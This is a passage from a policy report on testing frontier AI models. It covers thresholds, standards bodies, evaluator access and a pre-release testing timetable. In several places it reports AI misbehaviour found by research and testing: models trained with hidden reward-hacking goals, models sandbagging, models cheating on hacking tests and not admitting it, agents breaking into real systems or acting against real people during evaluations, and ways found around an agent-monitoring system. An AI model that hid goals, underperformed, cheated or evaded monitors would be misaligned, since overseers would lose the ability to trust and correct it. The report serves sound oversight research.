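| Training compute | EU AI Act: more than 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| Training compute and revenue | Illinois: more than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | No |
| Revenue and spending | FRONTIER Act (bill): two tiers of developer | Partly; a yearly audit but no licensed verifier |
| Benchmark scores | Hassabis's plan | Yes, if the benchmarks include biology or programming |
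| Classified test | Executive Order 14409: hacking ability | No |

Illinois would not require an audit of Kestrel's developer, although Kestrel may contain as much information about pathogens as any model on sale. The executive order would not cover Kestrel either, because the order applies only to hacking.

One advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows before training whether the model will exceed it. But training methods improve, so a model below the threshold next year may be more capable than one above it today. The EU partly deals with this by letting the Commission also designate models below its threshold. Revenue and spending show whether a company can afford an audit, but they are a poor guide to danger because a company can earn almost nothing from a powerful model it gives away.

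Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but a developer has to run them to learn whether a model must be tested. Hassabis wants the standards body to keep updating the benchmarks that define a frontier model. UK AISI took a similar approach in its first year, when it says it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best available. A moving threshold makes sense for a small team that wants to learn about the newest systems, but in a compulsory scheme, a model that needed testing this year could be exempt next year just because other models had improved.

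Classified tests are the hardest for developers to train for, but also the hardest for anyone outside the government to correct. The most practical arrangement would probably combine methods. A low compute or spending threshold could determine which developers have to report a model, and a short test of several dangerous abilities could show which models need a full evaluation. Under this arrangement, Kestrel would get at least the short test.

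### Why benchmarks wear out

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on UK AISI's simulated company network, a result that shows how a test can stop being informative. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same score, so the result does not show how reliable the model is or whether it could break into a better-defended network. If the next flagship model also scores 12 out of 12, evaluators will not be able to tell from this test whether it is more dangerous.

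Evaluators call a test saturated when it can no longer rank the best models, though it can still show when a smaller or open-weight model reaches their level. A benchmark can also fail through contamination, which means that a model has seen the questions or similar ones in training and scores higher than it would on new ones. The International Network suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private.

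Updating tests every quarter, as Hassabis proposes, would require a large permanent staff. A body covering five kinds of risk would have to review 20 sets of tests a year. For each set that needed replacing, specialists would write new tasks, and others would solve them to find mistakes and measure how long people take. The body would then need to run the old and new versions on the same models, because a score of 50% on harder tasks is not equivalent to 50% on the old ones. It would also need a rule for which version applies if a developer starts testing in March and finishes in April, after an update.

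Hassabis proposes developing the tests with the leading developers at first, and later having the body create held-out tests without them. Governments have some experience of keeping test details private. UK AISI did so with its detailed methods in 2024 to prevent manipulation, according to the British trade association techUK (2024). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data kept from their developers.

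Keeping a test secret is difficult when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the questions pass through them. The body would need either its own secure computers or a binding promise from the developer not to record the questions or train on them. Secrecy also prevents outside scientists from finding faulty questions. The body could publish most questions when it retires them, so that critics could at least check its past work, but it could not safely publish those that reveal how to make a weapon.

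### The usual timetable

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) normally gives a committee 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, which needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. ISO then reviews the standard at least every five years. At OpenAI's recent pace of one flagship model every 75 days, the company would release 14 models during a three-year standards project.

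Europe has been no faster at writing standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked the main European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to finish the most delayed standards by the end of 2026. By contrast, a smaller group of independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in less than ten months, with comments from hundreds of participants.

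One benefit of the slow process is that countries without a frontier developer get a vote. Another is that a country that used an ISO standard to keep a foreign model off its market would find it easier to answer a charge of protectionism, because World Trade Organization members are generally expected to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

A sensible compromise would put definitions, record-keeping and evaluators' qualifications in a slow-moving international standard and leave the tests to a body that can change them quickly. NIST's outline for an international standard on AI testing takes a similar approach, proposing a general framework without detailed instructions on methods because the methods are changing so fast. After writing a first draft, NIST would hand it to ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, and have no more influence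 than an ordinary contributor. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' membership group, wanted something more specific. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asks for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, since tests designed for narrower systems may not suit it.

### Who is drafting now

Several groups are already writing documents that could become standards, but for different audiences. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 12 October, is for developers. It identifies the practices the institute considers most urgent and offers to develop them with industry. It argues that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The institute does not want to make the practices compulsory itself, although they could later inform formal standards.

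The Frontier Model Forum has also written four technical reports for developers, which cover risk thresholds, tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards and outside assessments. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes how member companies use outside assessors "where appropriate". Under that wording, the company decides when an outside assessor is necessary. Most plans for compulsory testing would take that decision away from it.

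NIST's documents cover both developers and evaluators. Its draft guidance on benchmarks, opened for comment in February (NIST, 2026), is mainly about how to run an evaluation. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision, the *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The practices include preparing technical controls, watching for unexpected activity, and confirming that an agent is contained before restarting it. Evaluators need such rules as much as developers do. The UK AI Security Institute reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own hacking tests.

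AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluators, dates from 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI systems, founded the forum and chairs it. In a later letter on embedded evaluators, the forum also asks developers to bring in several evaluation groups with different expertise, and to let those groups disclose where they disagree with one another or with the company.

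The Appia Foundation covers the widest range of products. Its host, the Linux Foundation, says Appia will produce criteria for checking AI models, systems and applications. Founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens. Working groups open to every member write the specifications, according to Nemko Digital, part of a testing and certification company that is also a member. If a bank buys a product that a supplier built on another company's model, Appia could let the bank reuse evidence about the model and check only what the supplier added. But Nemko Digital cautions that meeting a specification does not automatically satisfy the law.

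None of these documents sets a level of danger at which every developer must hold back a model. They mostly cover how to test, what to record and how to prepare for accidents, which are easier for companies and governments to agree on.

### Who should hold the pen

Developers know their models best because their staff have watched them fail throughout training and know which tools and instructions bring out their full ability. A standard written without developers' help could specify a test that makes a dangerous model look weak. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that assessments disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. An evaluator with no commercial interest in the outcome could reasonably ask for the same disclosures.

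Developers gain from easy tests. At a workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected to companies both writing and grading their own tests.

Handing the work to evaluators does not remove the conflict of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's independence rules overlook a tester's recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He writes that the rules require disclosure when a competitor owns part of an evaluator, but do not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling one. He also thinks the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model. His description of the forum's members as substantially tied to the AI industry may be too sweeping,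 but the omission of job offers is a serious gap, because a tester could be negotiating a much better-paid job at the company whose model they are testing.

A standards body needs developers' expertise more for deciding how to run a test than for deciding how much danger the public should accept. It could therefore let them comment on both decisions but vote on neither. It could publish their comments with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them, as US agencies do when they make regulations. Hassabis's gradual approach is riskier because he gives no date for the body to stop developing its tests with the companies. By then it might have adopted the companies' thresholds, and changing them would look unfair.

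### Counting a result in another country

If every country ran its own full evaluation, a developer would have to repeat similar tests many times, and small countries would struggle to run any. Other industries avoid some of this repetition through mutual recognition. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, have had to accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and good practice. Each country can still decide whether to allow the chemical. Under a similar arrangement for AI, other countries would accept a British test result but decide for themselves whether the model should be on sale.

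Governments tend to rely less on foreign certification as the stakes rise. More than 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for computer products, but in 2014 they limited this mostly to the lower levels of scrutiny. European regulators relied heavily on American certification of Boeing aircraft until two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. They then did their own review and let the plane fly again about two months after the Americans had. Governments would probably accept foreign test results on an AI model's general ability long before they trusted another country's judgement of its biological weapons risk.

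Britain and the United States have gone furthest in cooperating on AI testing. They agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and by the end of that year they had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The wider network of institutes ran a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, covering fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The network completed its first guidance on good practice at its Seoul meeting in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute expects this to make evaluations easier to compare. But the guidance covers only existing, automatically graded tests. It leaves out tests that attack safeguards and tests of what a model tends to do, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents. Governments therefore could not yet rely on it to recognise a full pre-release evaluation.

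A joint statement by 21 countries and the EU in September 2026 showed wider political interest in cooperation, but it cannot by itself require a regulator to accept a foreign test. OpenAI hopes that Appia's shared terms will help national institutions trust one another's work, but the institutions would still need a law or agreement to give that work any official effect.

Testers abroad would also need access to the models. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had examined them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* attributes this to Politico, which cited two anonymous sources. UK AISI said Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. By 12 October, Britain's AI minister had announced that the institute was testing the latest generation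 of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he acknowledged, in remarks carried by The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot assume such access is permanent. A country that must ask another government for access to each model is poorly placed to insist that that government recognise its test results.

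### Chinese and open-weight models

China does not belong to the network, and it has no agreement with the United States to recognise each other's tests. Sharing the tests would be awkward because each government would have to reveal which attacks it could detect, and each might suspect the other of going easy on its own companies.

Chinese and Western researchers remain in contact on AI safety. The steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety, includes scientists from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, several leading Western researchers and the head of the Frontier Model Forum. They took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit any government. Such a group could still compare methods on an older model whose abilities are no longer secret, to find out whether Chinese and Western testers reach similar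 results before anything important depends on those results.

Foreign testers can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. But such tests can usually start only once the model is public, which is too late for a bad result to stop the release.

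The time to prepare is also getting shorter. UK AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays this small, a safeguard that a standard requires for a closed model may give only about half a year of protection before a model with similar hacking ability is free to download.

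A standard for open-weight models would have to assume that users will alter them. Developers might protect against misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data. The AI Security Institute tested this on open-weight models that work with proteins and found it effective, but said it might not survive fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further on new data. Testers would have to try to restore the missing knowledge and then measure what the altered model could do.

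## What evaluators are allowed to see

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to uncover hidden behavior. With a closed model, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to do this, or to do almost anything beyond typing questions into the public product. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders access similar to an employee's. They have since given several groups access, but the companies still decide which groups get it, what those groups can see and for how long.

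### The ladder of access

The kinds of access can be roughly ranked into levels, each of which lets an evaluator answer a question that the lower levels don't. An evaluator can have a high level of access without all the lower ones. For example, one who has interviewed staff may never have had permission to fine-tune the model.

| Access | Question it lets an evaluator answer |
|---|---|
| Public interface | What can an ordinary user get the model to do? |
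| Higher usage limits | How often does it do something rare, and how much do extra attempts help? |
| Reduced safeguards | What could it do for someone who got round the filters? |
| Visible reasoning text | Did it fail for lack of ability, or did it cheat or suspect a test? |
| Fine-tuning | Does it have abilities that no prompt brings out, and do its safeguards survive retraining? |
| Internal activations and weights | Does its internal processing contradict its answers? |
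| Training records | Did training reward the bad behaviour or include the test questions? |
| Incident logs | Has it misbehaved in real use? |
| Staff interviews | What did the company know but leave out of its records? |
| Undeployed models | What is the company already using that no outsider has tested? |

Usage limits can keep evaluators from seeing rare behavior. If a model hides what it did once in every 10,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 tasks, and a public account would probably hit its limit long before that.

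SecureBio found the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's training when it tested with the next level of access, a version with reduced safeguards. A tester limited to the public version would have missed it.

Reasoning text is the working a model writes before it answers, and public products often show only a summary of it. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, says Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it read this text while testing their internal models. In 2025 OpenAI also gave UK AISI policy documents, models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Reasoning text can mislead, however. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned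 the hint only 25% of the time.

Activations are the numbers a model computes from its weights while it processes a request. An evaluator with access to activations can look for an internal sign that the model has recognised a test, suppress that sign, and see whether the behaviour changes. An evaluator with a copy of the weights can do this on their own computers, where the developer cannot watch, but few developers would hand over a copy.

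The last four rungs concern the company as much as the model. For its review of Anthropic's first pilot risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such material lets an outsider check an argument as well as a test score. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

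Undeployed models are at the top of the list because a developer may use a model for months before selling it. A January 2025 article listed on METR's *Updates* page calls pre-release testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risk, since a model can be dangerous while only the company is using it. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test, confirmed this risk.

### Evidence that deeper access finds more

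The most direct comparison of access levels is an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the automated scorer used in its training, including by exploiting the scorer's known mistakes. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model requests, did not.

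The experiment involved one model and four teams, and the teams differed in their members as well as their access. The three successful teams had both weights and data, so the result does not show which they needed. The researchers also planted the flaw, and one that arose by accident might be easier or harder to find.

The evidence for fine-tuning is somewhat better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers led by UK AISI prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A second team could not reliably identify the underperforming models from their answers, because these models imitated weaker ones well. Training them on a single correct demonstration restored their full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

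Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, using five attacks that changed only the input and six that altered the model itself. Their *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* reports that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best of these methods. An evaluator who isn't allowed to fine-tune the model could easily conclude that it no longer had the knowledge.

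No comparable experiment seems to exist for training records, incident logs or interviews. To run one, a developer would have to give two similar teams the same model but only one of them the records. The available evidence is a series of single cases. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, for example, METR and Redwood Research used internal code to find ways around the company's monitoring of its agents. An outsider could hardly have found these flaws through the public product, but the case does not show how much less the two groups would have found with, say, only the documentation.

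More access does not always settle a question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain about what it meant.

### Four levels of assurance

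Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that auditors can state how much confidence their report justifies. Readers can't tell from the word "audited" alone whether an outsider spent a week with the public product or a year inside the company.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system. The auditor has some non-public information but relies heavily on the company's statements, so the conclusion is only as reliable as they are. Brundage and colleagues call this the highest level of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Most outside assessments fall short of it because they use only public information and public products.

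At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information than at AAL-1, relies less on what the company says, and examines risks across the whole company. A developer might pass an AAL-1 audit of the model it sells while neglecting the security of a stronger one it uses internally, and an AAL-2 audit should catch that. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

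At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. AAL-4 auditing is continuous and could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet. To rule out a secret training run, for instance, an auditor would need to account for nearly all the computing power the company owns or rents, and no one has shown how to do that without exposing everything else the computers are doing.

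These levels grade the audit, not the model, so auditors could find a model very dangerous at AAL-2, or find nothing wrong at AAL-1 because they had not looked far enough. The paper also says findings should state the assumptions they depend on and expire when those no longer hold, which for a frontier model could be within days or weeks.

SecureBio's three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra fit AAL-1 at best. METR's later work inside Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1, but its level is hard to determine because the company still withholds some categories of information. Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organizations would gain work if companies adopted the levels. The paper's low rating of current practice is still credible because it also applies to their own work.

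### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside teams who could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). These teams would have "employee-like access" that continued from one release to the next. On the same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment.

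The negotiations that followed were harder than the pledges suggested. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its talks.

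Ten days later Anthropic gave METR access. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture, or internal design. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions.

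METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organisations can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and early versions of models, and talk to the engineers responsible, depending on the assessment.

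| Evaluator and host | People and time | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged documents or architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not specified | Biological and chemical chapter of the August risk report | Lowest tier of access |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Not specified | Model tests, attacks on safeguards, alignment | Terms unsettled when announced |
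| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Not specified | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second study depends on further agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with eight more planned in 2027 | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, documents and researchers |
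| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not specified | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's plan uses several levels of access. Apollo will check whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer, whether strong tests could provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. An evaluator with only the finished model could attempt the strong tests and perhaps part of the check on reasoning.

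The OpenAI agreements give evaluators less access than employees have. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that they are short pilots without access to the company's internal chat, and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose in Amodei's essay. He still welcomes the work because nobody forced OpenAI to allow it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an outside team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but ITPro also reports that each evaluator's scope is limited.

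Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that. The rule protects the company from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence least likely to be in the files. Employees may also hesitate to talk. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators, said publicly that the new terms would make it easy for the company to hide things.

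### Inspectors in power plants and banks

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the idea of embedding evaluators to the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two at each site. Federal rules give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is close to Amodei's phrase. The plant must also give them an office, and its staff must not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors normally move on after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

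Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking but admits that the parallel is imperfect. US regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. The law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath.

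Both kinds of inspector work for the government, and the host cannot make them leave. Anthropic invited METR's team, which has no power to compel answers. But METR can tell the public much more than a bank examiner can, because examiners' reports are confidential.

Permanent access has not prevented serious failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid over a period of years, while resident inspectors worked at the site. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives while about 65 federal examiners were stationed at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted important data on the trades from its regular reports to the examiners.

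Six people seems a very small team for a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that a team that size would spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in ran into this problem. Three researchers had six days on site in total, and according to Mother Jones, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose summaries were often wrong or left out key details.

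### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reason to be careful about what they show evaluators. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and keeps information at the strictest level from most of its own staff. It has still had two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

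In on-site work, the evaluator uses the developer's equipment in the developer's building. During the three-week exercise at OpenAI, staff escorted both researchers, and the devices they used never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This arrangement makes it hard to remove a large file while still allowing a wide search. But the developer can see which documents the evaluator opens, and employees will probably speak less freely in front of an escort. METR has asked to interview staff privately.

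**Secure enclaves.** A secure enclave is a protected computing environment that can run the developer's model and the evaluator's test together without letting either side copy the other's part. Some chips do this by encrypting data while they process it, and can produce a cryptographic record of which program ran. An enclave would help with held-out tests because the developer would no longer receive the questions in readable form. The evaluator must still make sure that the developer has loaded the real model. If the developer has to approve every result that leaves the enclave, it can suppress unwelcome ones.

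In a **remote query**, the evaluator writes a question, such as how many agents tried to switch off a monitor last month, and the developer runs the search and returns the answer without sharing the raw records. This protects secrets best but weakens independence most, because the developer learns what the evaluator suspects and the evaluator cannot tell whether an answer of zero is accurate or the result of a careless search. As a partial check, the evaluator could ask about incidents it already knows of and see whether the developer's search finds them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise records that are too sensitive to share, though the Hugging Face investigation showed how unreliable such summaries can be.

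Evaluators with security clearance can see classified intelligence about weapons and attackers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes that a small group inside the intelligence agencies help refine the tests without writing them. Ratings would be public, some findings would go only to the developer, and the details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. Clearance adds a second gatekeeper, because the government can refuse it to a critic or revoke it. A cleared evaluator may also be unable to explain a warning to the public.

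Confidentiality prevents METR's team at Anthropic from sharing its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, so those colleagues cannot check its reasoning. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would make leaks less likely, but it would also make it harder to compare companies, which is one of the main reasons to use an outside evaluator.

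Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because its evaluators may also work for competitors. It says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter, but this leaves Anthropic to decide which ones do. For example, if a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, an evaluator who didn't know this might keep trusting the model's text even though it revealed less of the reasoning.

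### Access that can be withdrawn

All of this access depends on the developer's continued consent. Nguyen and colleagues write that developers usually grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, and renew it for each release. An evaluator who upsets the developer may not get access to the next model, and OpenAI's new agreements leave much of that pressure in place. Apollo's access ends after four months, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second study but have not yet committed to it.

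It is hard to show that fear of losing access has softened a report, because an evaluator would be unlikely to admit it. One case suggests that criticism does not always end an evaluator's access. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May, and five months later Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any outside group. But Anthropic had just made a very public promise, and few other evaluators had METR's experience.

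Developers sometimes have a sound reason to cut off access. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026), Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its models in the summer of 2026, after three of them had broken into real computer systems during evaluations, and later resumed the tests with stricter rules. OpenAI also set out to make outside tests safer after a testing company, Irregular, accidentally left its models connected to the internet. A guarantee of access has to allow for such pauses, or a developer would have to keep supplying a dangerous model to a laboratory that could not contain it.

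The least demanding proposal is disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to disclose the nature of their access and the wider terms of their work, and wants developers to help them do so. METR also wants to report limits on its access. A developer could still withdraw, but customers and regulators would know. Disclosure works best when an evaluator already has a public role, because otherwise nobody notices when a company doesn't invite it.

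Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit by contract to several years of both funding and access, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. The contract could list the minimum access for each kind of test, require notice before termination and oblige the developer to give its reasons publicly. Developers could still refuse to sign. If one signed and then broke the contract, an evaluator would have to sue a much richer company to enforce it, and the model might be obsolete by the time a court ruled. A standards body could help by signing the contracts for all evaluators, since a developer that broke one would then be in dispute with the whole scheme.

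Only a law could bind every developer. British company law gives financial auditors a right to see a company's accounts at any time and to demand explanations from its staff, and makes it a crime to knowingly mislead them. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for the largest online platforms, which must give their outside auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions and not try to influence the audit. In both cases the company usually chooses its auditor, so a legal right to information can work even for a private firm that the company hires.

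Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission and the experts it appoints have the right to demand access, but an evaluator invited by the developer does not. The FRONTIER Act's licensing scheme would stop the largest American developers from ending outside review. They could still replace a strict verifier with a more lenient one unless the law both guaranteed the verifier's access and protected it from dismissal.

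A workable law would probably let a developer suspend an evaluator's access after a leak or a loss of control, but require the developer to notify the regulator immediately and restore access by a fixed date unless the regulator agreed to an extension. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge whether the developer had a real security problem or was using security as an excuse.

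## How a test is run before release

Even with good access, an evaluator has only a few weeks to reach a reliable finding about a model that its developer may still be changing. Hassabis's plan, the executive order and the American AI Security Act all use a 30-day period. That is enough for a serious test if the evaluator has prepared well, the developer delivers the model on time and nothing goes wrong.

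### Thirty days

No standard prescribes the schedule below. It shows how one team might divide a month between a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards.

| Days | Stage | What it needs | What testers cut first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Agree scope | A written list of risks, model versions, permissions and publication terms | Risks for which they have no test ready |
| 3 | Receive a near-final model | The launch candidate and a version with reduced safeguards | One of the two versions |
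| 4–5 | Check the set-up | Trial runs and a sealed test environment | Trial runs of the longest tasks |
| 6–12 | Run automated tests | Finished tests, computing power and high usage limits | Repeat attempts |
| 8–18 | Run expert and human-comparison tests | Specialists, and results from people on the same tasks | New trials with human participants |
| 13–20 | Look for invalid results | Complete transcripts and people to read them | Reading by hand |
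| 21–22 | Report | Time for the developer to check for errors and secrets | The account of what remains uncertain |
| 23–26 | Fix | The developer's engineers | Fixes that require more training |
| 27–30 | Re-test | The version the public will get | Every test the model passed the first time |

A month is long enough to run existing tests but not to develop new ones. The AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours building its first sets of tests. Harder tests also need expensive material. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a tougher hacking benchmark based on unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

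When the model arrives, the tester needs to record its exact version so that everyone knows what the results apply to. Usage limits can then waste much of the month. Axios reports that researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its cap. Usage is measured in tokens, short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, ten attempts at a task that used 100 million tokens each would take a week.

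Testers check the set-up by confirming that the model's tools work, that each task has a solution and that the model cannot reach anything outside the test. If they skip this check, a capable model can look weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves a model can do at least that much. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the fault may lie in the test.

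Automated tests are the easiest stage to shorten, since a tester can run each task fewer times. The AI Security Institute has released a tool that continues testing where a result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise. Expert tests are harder to shorten because a virologist has to read the model's advice and judge whether it would work, and a trial that compares people with and without the model's help needs participants, training and supervision. A new trial rarely fits into a month, so testers mostly rely on human results they collected earlier.

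Checking for invalid results deserves more time than it usually gets. A model can reach the right answer by breaking the rules of the task, which makes it look more capable than it is. UK AISI looked for this in five models' runs on its hacking tests, 475 per model. According to The Decoder, the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

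Testers cannot rely on a model to tell them whether it cheated. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not reliably admit what they had done when asked, and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI uses a second AI model to flag suspicious runs and has people review the transcripts. At half an hour each, 475 transcripts would take one reviewer about six weeks. AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time for this work.

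After the report, the developer fixes what it can and the tester checks the result. SecureBio had time to check the fix to GPT-6.2 Astra because it found the gap in the first week. A fix that arrives on day 29 leaves time to repeat only the tests the model failed, so the tester can't check whether the change created a new weakness elsewhere. Some testers told Axios they now get days instead of weeks. On the schedule described here, SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra would have ended during the set-up check.

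### Claude Mythos Preview

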